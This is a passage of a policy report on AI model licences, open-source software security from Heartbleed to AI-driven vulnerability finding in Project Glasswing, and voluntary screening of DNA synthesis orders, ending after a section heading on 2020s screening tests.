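AI developers have nevertheless revived restrictions on use. Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) let people download, modify and share a model but forbid certain uses, such as harassment, disinformation and malware. Meta's licence for its Llama models has a similar list and requires any company with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) found that the share of models under such licences rose from almost nothing to over 20% within 18 months of mid-2022. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) put the share at 12.1%, against 61.5% for ordinary open-source licences. The later study covered ten times as many models, so the lower share may not mean that developers abandoned the restrictions.

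McDuff and colleagues support these licences but concede that tools for checking whether people obey them are "severely lacking". Scanning somebody's code can reveal that it includes a model, but not whether they are using the model to write a novel or to harass someone.

Researchers can more easily check whether applications keep the licence terms of the models they use. Jewitt and colleagues traced 362,424 links between a model and an application that used it, and judged that 35.5% conflicted with the model's licence. Most of these conflicts were between a permissively licensed application and a model with use restrictions. Only 0.4% of applications using such a model kept the model's terms, compared with 25.3% for copyleft models. The study compares licence labels, so it doesn't show that anyone used a model for a forbidden purpose. If an application loads a model from Hugging Face without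 distributing it, the developer might also owe users less than the label suggests. Only 3.2% of the links were flagged under a European Commission compatibility table, which largely leaves out AI-specific terms. Still, someone who receives one of these applications would often not learn that the restrictions exist.

Model developers and users neglect even the simplest licence conditions. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that 95.8% of models labelled with permissive licences lacked the licence text. Only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of the applications in the same audit. When a model did come with complete notices, only 5.75% of the applications using it preserved them. The gap between models and applications suggests that much of the problem is habit. Programmers have been adding licence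 files to software for decades, while someone who uploads a model can pick a licence name as a label.

Users sometimes check compliance themselves. In March 2026 the coding company Cursor launched Composer 2, and users found signs that it was based on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi's licence requires large commercial products to display its name prominently. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor confirmed the connection after users pressed it. But Willison (2026) quotes a Moonshot statement describing the use as part of "an authorized commercial partnership", so Cursor may not have broken any terms. As with Linksys, people could check because the product was public and the licence condition concerned credit.

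Licences on model weights may also lack the legal basis that made copyleft work. Henderson and Lemley argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that copyright probably doesn't protect weights, since a court could see them as purely functional. If so, people need no permission to copy them, and the developer has nothing to license. A contract might still bind someone who accepted the terms, but not a third person who got the weights or the model's output from someone else. By the end of 2024 no developer had sued to enforce such terms, although many people had used open image generators to make sexual images of others without their consent, which the licences forbid. The San Francisco City Attorney did sue the operators of websites that made such images, under public law. Henderson and Lemley prefer this approach because it lets legislators, not companies,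 decide which uses to forbid. It also reaches people who never accepted a licence.

Google, one of the largest developers, has since dropped use restrictions from the licence for its newest open-weight Gemma models. The *Gemma Terms of Use* prohibited a list of harmful uses, but in April 2026 Google released Gemma 4 under the permissive Apache licence, which has no such list. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) presents the change as freeing developers from "prescriptive terms of service" and says that people had downloaded earlier Gemma models over 400 million times. The old terms probably deterred few people intent on misusing Gemma. They may have mattered more to businesses whose lawyers read licences, and those businesses now have one less reason to choose a competitor's model.

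## Securing open-source software, 2014 to 2026

Almost all open-source licences offer the program "as is" and disclaim responsibility for defects, so its authors have no duty under the licence to repair a flaw, even in code that runs on millions of computers. Between 2014 and 2026, four security failures led companies, package registries and eventually the European Union to take on some of that responsibility. People now find flaws much faster than in 2014, but the process of writing and installing fixes has improved far less.

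### Heartbleed and pooled funding

In April 2014, researchers at Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, an open-source library that many web servers used for encryption. OpenSSL's heartbeat feature lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short text and states its length, and the second sends the text back. OpenSSL didn't check that the stated length was correct. Someone who sent one letter and claimed to have sent 64,000 got back the letter followed by whatever was next to it in the server's memory, which could include passwords or the server's private key. The flaw had been in the code for more than two years.

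Durumeric and colleagues later estimated that 24% to 55% of popular HTTPS sites were initially vulnerable to Heartbleed. OpenSSL released a fix on the day the flaw was announced, and two days later the share had fallen to 11%. About three weeks after the announcement, the researchers emailed the operators of some servers that were still vulnerable and waited to email others. Operators who got the early email patched at a rate nearly 50% higher, so a simple reminder helped even though the flaw had made headlines around the world. In January 2017, the search engine Shodan still found nearly 200,000 vulnerable services.

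Before Heartbleed, OpenSSL had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Within three weeks of the announcement, the Linux Foundation, a non-profit funded mainly by technology companies, launched the Core Infrastructure Initiative. About a dozen companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, each promised $100,000 a year for three years. The money paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and supported other widely used projects, such as OpenSSH, which administrators use to control servers remotely.

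The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) took over this role in 2020. Alpha-Omega, a related project, has made more than 70 grants totaling over $20 million, according to the Linux Foundation. These sums are small for the companies that pay them but can make a large difference to a project with one or two maintainers. Funders have to know which projects need the money before something goes wrong.

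### Log4Shell

Java programs use a library called Log4j to record events, such as failed logins. In 2021, if a recorded message contained a certain kind of instruction, Log4j would fetch code from an internet address and run it. An attacker could therefore take over some servers by typing a line of text into a login form. An engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported the flaw privately on 24 November, and it became public on 9 December. Log4j's maintainers, who were mostly volunteers, released a fix and then three more versions that month as people found further problems.

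Many companies didn't know whether they were exposed. Google's researchers found that most of the affected Java packages used Log4j indirectly, through another package. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, reported that one US government department spent 33,000 hours on its response. The board knew of no significant attacks on critical infrastructure, but expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

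In 2024, 13% of Log4j downloads were still of vulnerable versions, according to Sonatype, which runs Maven Central, the main registry for Java packages. Safe versions had been available there for free for nearly three years. Some of the vulnerable downloads came from automated systems that rebuild old programs, and some of those programs may not have used the dangerous feature. Even so, many developers had evidently never changed the Log4j version number in their own files.

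Log4Shell also prompted the Linux Foundation and OpenSSF to request a larger sum. The plan they published in May 2022 would cost about $150 million over two years, and companies initially pledged $30 million.

### The xz backdoor

Heartbleed and Log4Shell were mistakes, but the third flaw was planted deliberately. Lasse Collin, a tired volunteer, maintained xz, a compression tool included in most versions of Linux. From late 2021, a contributor using the name Jia Tan gained his trust by sending useful improvements, while other accounts complained about Collin's slow progress and urged him to share control. Collin made Jia Tan a co-maintainer. In February and March 2024, Jia Tan released two versions of xz that contained a backdoor. On some Linux systems, it would have let whoever held a particular secret key run commands through the remote-login service.

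Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logging in to a test machine took about half a second longer than it should. He traced the delay to xz and described the backdoor on a public security mailing list on 29 March. Linux distributions, which assemble and test complete versions of the operating system, withdrew the infected releases within days. The backdoor had mainly reached test versions, because distributions usually test new software for months before releasing it to most users. Nobody has publicly identified Jia Tan.

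Open code helped Freund investigate, but luck also played a large part, because the attacker had hidden the backdoor well and could have made it run faster. Digital signatures did not help, because they let users check only who released a file and whether anyone has altered it since, and Jia Tan had signed the infected releases as a legitimate maintainer. More money might have given Collin a colleague he knew, but funders had not identified xz as a project at risk.

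### Attacks on package registries

Most programmers get open-source code through a package registry, a website from which their tools download components automatically. Someone who takes over a maintainer's registry account can send malicious code to everyone who installs that maintainer's packages. To make this harder, registries began requiring two-factor login, which takes more than a password. GitHub, which owns the JavaScript registry npm, required it for maintainers of the 100 most widely used packages in early 2022 and later for several hundred others. The Python registry, PyPI, required it for everyone from January 2024. About 95% of the code contributors GitHub told to adopt it during 2023 did so.

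In September 2025 attackers got around the two-factor rule by sending an npm maintainer a convincing email and using a fake website to collect both his password and his one-time code. They then published malicious versions of 18 packages that together had more than two billion downloads a week. Other developers noticed within hours, and the attackers stole little.

A worm called Shai-Hulud followed a week later. Each infected package searched the developer's computer for access tokens, which let automated tools log in, and used them to infect that developer's own packages. Hive Pro's *Shai-Hulud*, a report by a security company, put the number of affected packages at between 180 and more than 500. GitHub removed the infected versions from npm, but organizations that had installed them still had to clean up their own systems. NCSC NZ (2025), New Zealand's cyber security agency, advised them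 to remove unnecessary apps from their GitHub accounts and watch for suspicious connections.

GitHub responded by phasing out long-lived tokens and promoting login methods that a fake website can't capture. It also encouraged "trusted publishing", in which npm accepts a package only from a build system that the maintainer has named in advance. The changes came too late to stop a second wave that November, which again spread through stolen tokens. Hive Pro's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Fuels Global NPM Supply-Chain Compromise* reports that more than 25,000 GitHub projects were affected and that some versions of the worm tried to delete users' files if they could not spread.

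The attacks continued in 2026 and increasingly targeted the build systems. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, counted two campaigns in April and two more waves in May, one of which began without stolen login details. In June an attacker bypassed code review and infected at least 32 packages in a collection belonging to Red Hat, a large Linux company.

The May attacks also exposed a limit of signed releases. Since 2023 npm has supported Sigstore, a free service that lets users check which build system produced a package. Aviatrix, a cloud security company, reports that attackers compromised over 600 packages that month and that malicious versions had valid Sigstore records. A valid record identifies the build system but doesn't show whether an attacker controlled it.

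Under the login rules, a stolen password alone is no longer enough to take over a major package. No registry can count the attacks that this prevented, so these failures don't show that the rules were useless. But each time a rule closed one route, attackers with enough patience found another.

### Memory-safe languages

Heartbleed was possible because OpenSSL is written in C, which lets a program read memory beyond the data it is supposed to use. Languages such as Rust and Java normally prevent this. Google has written much of Android's new code in such languages since 2019, and the share of Android vulnerabilities involving memory errors fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024. Google did not rewrite most of the old code, because older code tends to have fewer undiscovered flaws.

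The benefit of memory-safe languages varies between projects. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data-transfer program written in C and installed on billions of devices. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* and other posts, Stenberg says that 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities confirmed in curl so far in 2026, or 17.3%, would probably not have occurred in a memory-safe language. That autumn somebody used AI agents to translate curl into Rust, reportedly for $8,600. Stenberg points out that the Rust version lacks fixes for about 200 bugs that curl's own developers fixed during the three weeks or so the translation took. A memory-safe language wouldn't have prevented Log4Shell, since Log4j was already written in one, Java, or the xz backdoor, which somebody inserted on purpose.

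### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, in force since December 2024, is the first broad law to assign responsibility for the security of software products, including the open-source code inside them. Its duties depend on a person's or organization's role:

| Role | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer: sells a product that contains software | Report attacks on its products | 11 September 2026 |
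| Manufacturer | Design products securely, check the components, fix flaws during a support period | 11 December 2027 |
| Steward: an organization, such as a foundation, that supports open-source projects meant for commercial use | Have a security policy, help to handle flaws, cooperate with authorities | 11 December 2027 |
| Unpaid contributor to a non-commercial project | None | – |

The reporting rules require a manufacturer to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, and to give more detail within 72 hours. They also cover severe security incidents. *Get Ready* (2026), by Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, notes that companies had previously shared such information mostly by choice. In July 2026, the European Commission issued guidance explaining, among other things, how the law applies to open-source software,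 according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

Stewards have lighter duties than manufacturers because they don't sell the product. The European Union's *Obligations of open-source software stewards* (2024) requires them to document a security policy that encourages developers to report flaws voluntarily. The law exempts them from the fines manufacturers face, which can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide sales, whichever is higher. Stewards' duty to report attacks seems to start in December 2027, when the article that extends it to them begins to apply, although TechTarget gives the date as September 2026.

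Early drafts of the law alarmed volunteers, who feared liability for code they had given away. The final version exempts hobby projects with no revenue or paid support, as CRA Experts' *Open source and the CRA* explains. A company that sells a product containing a volunteer's code is responsible for that code. From December 2027, a manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component must tell the maintainer and share any fix it has written. This could relieve maintainers of some work, or bring them thousands of new reports from companies that have found flaws but not fixed them. It is too early to judge the law's effects, since the reporting rules have applied for less than three months.

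### Project Glasswing

By 2026, AI models could find flaws faster than maintainers could read the reports. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, because attackers could have used it too. Instead, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave early access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The project was an attempt to use the preparation window before similar abilities spread, which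 Anthropic expected to happen soon.

Companies that control their own code made quick progress. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, according to Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), and Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) and an earlier version quoted on the Openwall mailing list (2026) show that open-source projects moved more slowly. The number of candidates in May comes from the May update.

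| Open-source findings by Claude models | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates, mostly unchecked | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Critics have focused on the small number of fixes. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in June that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details (Schneier, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, 2026). In November VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, just 15 more than in September. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, also found that attackers had exploited two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic.

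VulnCheck was right to question Anthropic's statement that outside reviewers had confirmed 94.2% of the findings they checked. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says that this figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. The other criticisms are weaker. The ledger withholds the details of a flaw until its disclosure period ends, which probably explains why it shows fewer fixes than the dashboard's 629. Comparing the fixes with all 37,966 candidates is misleading, because Anthropic had reported only about one in seven candidates to a maintainer. And if defenders fix a flaw before attackers learn of it, nobody should expect to see attacks that exploit it.

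The shortage of maintainers' time is a more serious problem. By May, several maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down, although a serious flaw took only two weeks to patch on average. In October, Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported that people had checked only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws. It announced OSS Scanner, a service that sends unreviewed reports to projects that ask for them, which moves the checking to the maintainers.

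The curl project signed up and received 45 vulnerability reports at once. Its maintainers decided that five were real vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and 36 were ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and the last recommended a change that would have created the flaw it warned about. Stenberg judged the reports high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. Anthropic had rated 44 of the 45 as low severity, so curl's experience provides little evidence about the serious flaws that people had checked first.

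Maintainers would have faced a flood of reports even without Anthropic. Stenberg thought somebody else would probably have found the same flaws in curl, since many people now have capable models. Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA* reports that the world's main catalogue of software vulnerabilities had added 88,601 entries in 2026 by 29 October, up 125% on the same date a year before. VulnCheck credits 442 of the year's entries to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the total. Glasswing probably helped most by finding some of the hardest flaws earlier, in time for the owners of major products to fix them.

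Other companies have tried to send maintainers less to read. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes how GitHub and Microsoft cut thousands of raw AI findings down to 99 checked reports for six projects. In June 2026 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others joined Akrites, a Linux Foundation (2026) scheme with a shared team to fix flaws and a single process for disclosing them. For flaws reported from January 2027, however, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* gives maintainers less time, shortening the usual wait before publication from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. Anthropic also promises to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it large numbers of reports. A shorter deadline makes sense if attackers can find the same flaws with their own models,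 but it will be hard on projects that are already behind.

The choice of partners was also contentious. Anthropic, a private company, decided whose software would be made safer first, and no public body had set the criteria. All 11 launch partners have their headquarters in the United States. CEPA's *Europe Should Blame Itself For Its Mythos Exclusion* says that Europe received no institutional access, although Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model. Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone's on notice* reports that confidentiality rules limited what partners could tell outsiders until Anthropic relaxed them.

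Anthropic widened access in stages. It added about 150 organizations in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In August it let business customers have their code scanned without giving them direct access to its latest model, Mythos 5, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access. Anthropic had to be selective if it wanted to keep the model from attackers, but its early choices favoured companies that already had large security teams.

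### Why registries and buyers could act as chokepoints

Maintainers usually fixed the best-known flaws quickly, but they could not install the fixes on other people's computers. Anyone may copy open-source code, so maintainers often don't know who has it. Mozilla can update most copies of Firefox automatically, but Log4j's maintainers could only publish a new version and hope that thousands of companies would adopt it.

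A registry has more power because nearly everyone who publishes or installs packages in a given language goes through it. A maintainer who disliked npm's login rules could publish elsewhere, but few users would follow because JavaScript tools fetch packages from npm by default. npm could also delete infected packages for everyone at once. Registries rarely use this power against code that is merely flawed. Maven Central, for example, still offers the vulnerable versions of Log4j because removing them would break programs that depend on them, including some that the flaw doesn't endanger.

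Large buyers and manufacturers can pay for work that maintainers would otherwise do unpaid, and can make security a condition of a contract. In 2022 the White House told federal agencies to use only software whose suppliers had attested to secure development practices. That rule affected many companies without regulating volunteers, but in January 2026 the White House ended it and left the decision to each agency. The Cyber Resilience Act, which applies to anyone who sells software products in the EU, will be harder to drop. Money still has to reach people who understand the code. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, warned that "grant funding alone" would not solve the problem of AI-generated reports, according to ADMIN Magazine's *Linux Foundation Announces New Funding to Bolster Open Source Security* (2026). He wanted people to help maintainers sort through the reports.

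## Voluntary screening of DNA orders, 2002 to 2019

Unlike a package registry, which distributes code that already exists, a DNA synthesis company makes a physical product for each customer, so its staff can review an order and refuse it before making anything. A few companies began screening orders in the early 2000s to keep dangerous DNA from people who might misuse it. By the end of 2009 five of the largest had agreed on common rules, although no law required them to.

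### Ordering DNA by post

A researcher who wants a gene enters its sequence on a supplier's website and pays, often by credit card. The company builds the DNA from chemical ingredients, checks that the sequence is correct and ships it by express mail. The weapons expert Jonathan Tucker counted some 50 companies that made gene-length DNA to order, mostly in the United States, Germany and China, in *Double-Edged DNA* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2010). Their customers used the DNA to study cells and develop vaccines and medicines.

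*Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (*Inoculating science*, 2018) argues that most groups able to assemble a virus from pieces of DNA could not make the pieces themselves. This made the suppliers a chokepoint, where checks could reach thousands of laboratories that nobody could supervise one by one. The chokepoint was incomplete because a skilled laboratory could make its own DNA with more time and effort, and many pathogens exist in nature.

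### Early warnings, 2002 to 2006

In 2002 Jeronimo Cello, Aniko Paul and Eckard Wimmer, of the State University of New York at Stony Brook, announced that they had made infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA. The virus paralysed or killed mice injected with it. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes the result as unsurprising, because virologists had produced poliovirus from copies of its genetic material since 1981. But the Stony Brook team did not need a natural sample of the virus. Until then, governments had tried to keep pathogens from terrorists mainly by guarding samples. Wimmer said the experiment was meant as a warning that guarding samples might no longer be enough.

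Three years later, American scientists reconstructed the influenza virus behind the 1918 pandemic, which had killed roughly 50 million people. No laboratory had kept the live virus, so researchers worked out its sequence from preserved tissue. They wanted to learn why the virus had been so deadly. A federal advisory board reviewed the work and supported publication, judging that the benefits to public health outweighed the risk of misuse.

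In 2005 New Scientist questioned 16 DNA suppliers and found that some made almost no checks on orders or customers, according to *Your bioweapon is in the mail* (2005). The magazine also reported a rare refusal, quoted in Bioethics Today's *The Bioweapon is In the Mail*. The Dutch company BaseClear rejected an order for a modified sequence from a hepatitis-like virus when the customer, who had used a Hotmail address, didn't answer its questions.

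In June 2006 James Randerson, a reporter at The Guardian, used an invented company name to order a fragment of the smallpox genome, which arrived at a house in London. The supplier had not screened the sequence, according to BioEd Online's *Newspaper investigation highlights bioterror fears*. The fragment was harmless by itself. It had 78 letters, about one part in 2,400 of the genome, and Randerson had consulted scientists to minimize the danger. Carlson (2006), in *Comments on Mail Ordering Smallpox Genes*, called the story poorly reported and not particularly useful. The order did show that a supplier might send part of a dangerous virus to a stranger without knowing what it was, though not that anyone could order smallpox by post.

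### How a company screens an order

Providers screen both the DNA and the customer. Software compares the ordered sequence, and the proteins it could produce, with databases of known sequences, including those of pathogens and toxins that governments regulate. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010) recommends that the software flag an order if any stretch of it resembles a regulated pathogen or toxin more closely than it resembles anything else in the databases.

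The company also confirms the customer's name, address and institution, and checks the name against government sanctions lists. Staff watch for warning signs, such as a customer who is evasive about their identity or has no apparent connection to biology.

If either check raises a concern, a person reviews the order. The reviewer works out what the matching sequence does, asks the customer how they plan to use it and may call the laboratory's safety officer to confirm the answer. In July 2009, for example, a Japanese government laboratory ordered 30% of the genome of Lujo virus, which causes a haemorrhagic fever and had been discovered the year before. Blue Heron, an American supplier, reviewed the request, decided it was legitimate and filled the order.

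When the answers are unsatisfactory, the company can refuse the order and report it. American suppliers can contact the FBI, but *Options for Synthetic DNA Order Screening, Revisited* (DiEuliis, Carter and Gronvall, 2017) points out that many countries had no suitable authority to receive such a report. Members of the industry's main consortium also warn one another about worrying orders, so that a customer refused by one member can't simply go to another. Companies keep records for at least eight years, which is how long US prosecutors have to bring charges for possessing a biological agent without a peaceful purpose.

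### False alarms

Nearly all flagged orders are legitimate. Harmless and dangerous microbes share many "housekeeping" genes, which keep any cell alive, so a gene ordered from a harmless microbe can look like part of a pathogen. Other orders contain pathogen genes for use in a vaccine or a diagnostic test. Tucker estimated that pathogen sequences made up about 1% of the market. If they made up the same share of orders, a company with 10,000 orders a month would have to review about 100 of them even if its software never made a mistake.

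Reviewers cost much more than software. Diggans and Leproust, who both worked for Twist Bioscience, a large DNA supplier, wrote in *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* (2019) that interpreting the software's matches generally took someone with a doctorate in bioinformatics. The J. Craig Venter Institute (2015) estimated from companies' reports that sequence screening and follow-up made up 1.5% to 3% of the companies' total costs.

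False alarms cost the supplier money first, and customers then face higher prices and delays. A supplier that doesn't screen avoids this expense, and its price advantage grows as DNA gets cheaper, because reviewers' time does not get cheaper too. If screening costs $2 an order, it adds 2% to a $100 order but 10% to a $20 one. A company can save money by flagging fewer orders, but the harm from a dangerous order it misses would fall mostly on other people.

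### Two codes and the US guidance

Many American and European suppliers were screening orders by the mid-2000s, each with its own methods. In 2006 Blue Heron and six other companies formed a group to agree on common practices. The group worked with the FBI on a way to report suspicious orders, but it relied on volunteers and gradually became inactive. In 2007 five German companies formed the International Association Synthetic Biology (IASB). The following year it circulated a draft code of conduct under which software would check every order and human experts would examine the matches.

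In mid-2009 the two largest suppliers, GeneArt of Germany and DNA2.0 of California, proposed replacing the experts with software that would compare orders with a list of worrying sequences. The companies would keep the list up to date. This would have been faster and cheaper but would have caught less, and they dropped the idea by September after the rest of the industry criticized it.

The IASB completed its code on 3 November 2009. On 19 November, GeneArt, DNA2.0, Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies announced a rival group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, with its own protocol. The two codes were almost the same, and both required human review. Tucker explains that they differed mainly in who wrote them. Any company could help draft the IASB code, whereas the consortium's founders wrote theirs in secret. Blue Heron and GeneArt had refused to sign the IASB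 code because it left technical decisions to an expert group that did not answer to them. Smaller companies worried that the consortium would ignore their interests, but its protocol became the industry's main standard.

In December 2006 a federal advisory board had recommended that the US government make screening compulsory. Officials chose voluntary guidance instead, partly because they feared that binding rules would hold back research and put American suppliers at a disadvantage, and partly because the technology was changing quickly. They published a draft eight days after the consortium's announcement. Scientists who met to discuss it objected that its screening method was weaker than those many companies already used. One warned that companies would lower their standards to match the draft because their competitors would.

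The final guidance of October 2010 kept the method but told suppliers that they could use a stronger one. The feared decline does not seem to have happened among the consortium's members, whose procedures still went beyond the guidance in 2017, according to DiEuliis and colleagues. But the government did not use its strongest means of getting DNA orders screened, which was to make screening a condition of research grants. The NIH had done this with its safety rules for recombinant DNA after Asilomar. The 2006 advisory board wanted a similar condition for DNA orders, and the J. Craig Venter Institute proposed one again in 2015, but researchers with federal grants could still buy from suppliers that didn't screen.

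### Why companies agreed

American software companies fought the encryption controls because they were losing foreign sales. DNA suppliers had much less to lose. Screening took a small part of their budgets, and turning away a few suspicious customers cost them almost no revenue. Some large buyers also insisted on it. The drug company AstraZeneca, for example, required its suppliers to follow the screening guidelines.

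Suppliers also wanted legal protection. If somebody used a company's DNA in an attack, victims might sue, and the company could argue that it had taken reasonable care if it had followed a recognized standard. A 2004 law banned making the smallpox virus without permission, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. It defined the virus so broadly that it arguably covered the one used in smallpox vaccine, and suppliers feared breaking the law by accident. Epstein and colleagues report that the founders of the 2006 group hoped to influence regulation before anything went wrong. All suppliers knew that one attack with mail-order DNA could ruin the whole industry's reputation.

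Tucker concluded that companies had little reason to cheat, because screening was too cheap for a company to undercut its competitors by skipping it, and the market for illicit orders was too small to sustain a business. His argument was plausible in 2010, but it depended on screening staying cheap compared with DNA. By 2017, DiEuliis and colleagues were warning that companies that screened risked becoming uncompetitive. Even so, the consortium had grown from 5 members to 11, including suppliers in China and South Korea, so the benefits of membership apparently still outweighed the cost.

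### What the 80% figure measures

*World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium's founding statement of 2009, said that the five founders had about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. This figure is the source of the common claim that the consortium covers 80% of the market. Capacity is how much DNA companies can make, which may differ from their share of orders. Within a day, European Biotechnology Science and Industry News' *Gene synthesis companies establish measures to counter bioterrorism* (2009) had reported the figure as a share of the market.

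The number then stayed the same while the membership changed. The J. Craig Venter Institute gave it for seven members in 2015, and DiEuliis and colleagues gave it for 11 in 2017. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, January 2026) reports that experts estimate that 20% of synthetic DNA orders "still go unscreened".

Subtracting 80% from 100% assumes that members screen everything and other companies screen nothing. The J. Craig Venter Institute found that many companies outside the consortium also followed the US guidance, so the unscreened share could be smaller than 20%. It could also be larger, because a company had to demonstrate that it could screen when it joined the consortium, but nobody was required to test it again, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022).

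Even if the 80% figure is right, the protection that screening gives depends on the customer. Suppose companies that handle 80% of orders screen them and catch 95% of the dangerous ones. They would stop 76% of dangerous orders from customers who choose a supplier at random (0.80 × 0.95). Of the other 24%, 20 percentage points would go to companies that don't screen, and screening would miss 4. Perfect screening by the same companies would raise the total only to 80%, whereas persuading every company to screen at the existing standard would raise it to 95%.

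A customer who knows which companies don't screen can order from one of them, and screening by the others won't catch that customer. Raising coverage from 80% to 99% achieves little against such a person if one willing supplier remains. Partial coverage works better against people who are impulsive or badly informed. It can also prevent accidents, for example by prompting a researcher who has ordered a gene from a dangerous pathogen to consider the risks.

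### Horsepox

In 2016 a Canadian team led by the virologist David Evans told a World Health Organization (WHO) committee that it had made horsepox, a virus thought to be extinct, from DNA bought from a commercial supplier. Many scientists had thought such large viruses too difficult to make. The work took six months and $100,000, according to *Policy Case Study Synthesis of Horsepox Virus* (Berger 2024). Evans was working with Tonix, an American company that hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Horsepox is a close relative of smallpox, which killed perhaps 300 million people in the 20th century before vaccination eradicated it.

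The WHO committee concluded that the horsepox synthesis had not required exceptional skill, much money or much time, according to Defense One's *It’s Getting Too Easy to Create Dangerous Viruses* (2017). *The De Novo Synthesis of Horsepox Virus* (2017) called the synthesis "an important Rubicon" for biosecurity. *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus* gave a less alarming assessment, describing the work as far from trivial and as proof of an ability that experts had already assumed. Other researchers have long argued that making a virus requires practical knowledge that people can't get from a published paper, and that this requirement protects the public more than any check on orders.

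Evans published the work in January 2018. Screening had not failed, because horsepox was not a regulated virus and Evans was an established scientist with a legitimate purpose, the kind of customer that checks are meant to let through. Funders, universities and governments should decide whether anyone does an experiment like this, since a supplier is poorly placed to judge.

The consortium tightened its rules in November 2017, after the news about horsepox came out. Members agreed not to make any DNA whose closest match was the smallpox virus, and to supply genes from regulated pathogens only to genuine research institutions. *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox* makes a case for what this report calls steering. It argues that people will still be able to recreate such viruses whatever governments do, but that governments can hinder misuse and make it easier to detect.

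### What the norm changed

Screening orders became the default at the largest suppliers. It did not delay gene synthesis, and its supporters never wanted it to. Part of the shift to default screening would have happened without the consortium, since several of its founders had been screening for years. The codes probably had more effect on how well suppliers screened than on whether they did. They helped defeat the cheaper proposal of 2009, and the consortium gave its members a shared database and a way to warn one another.

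Nobody knows whether screening prevented an attack. By 2010 Blue Heron's system had flagged many pathogen sequences, but its reviewers had found no customer with malicious intent. Perhaps few such people try to buy DNA. Screening may also have deterred them or sent them to other suppliers, or the reviewers may have believed a false story. The absence of any publicly known attack with synthetic DNA is consistent with all of these explanations. Refusals are also hard to interpret, since BaseClear's silent customer could have been a terrorist or a student who lost interest.

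Surveys of suppliers cannot count the orders that people decided not to place, because those orders leave no record. Suppliers could have counted the orders they flagged, refused or reported, but in 2017 DiEuliis and colleagues still listed the numbers flagged and reported as unknown. Outsiders could also have sent suppliers harmless test orders to measure how often suppliers caught a suspicious order, but researchers did this on a larger scale only in the 2020s.

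## Tests of DNA screening and the move towards law, 2020 to 2026

In October 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested 38 DNA suppliers by ordering fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from them, and 36 sent the DNA. The test became leading evidence in a campaign for compulsory screening, which many of the suppliers support. The US government, which had previously issued only voluntary guidance, has since added a screening condition to research grants, but as of December 2026 no federal law requires a company to screen its orders.

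### The 1918 influenza orders

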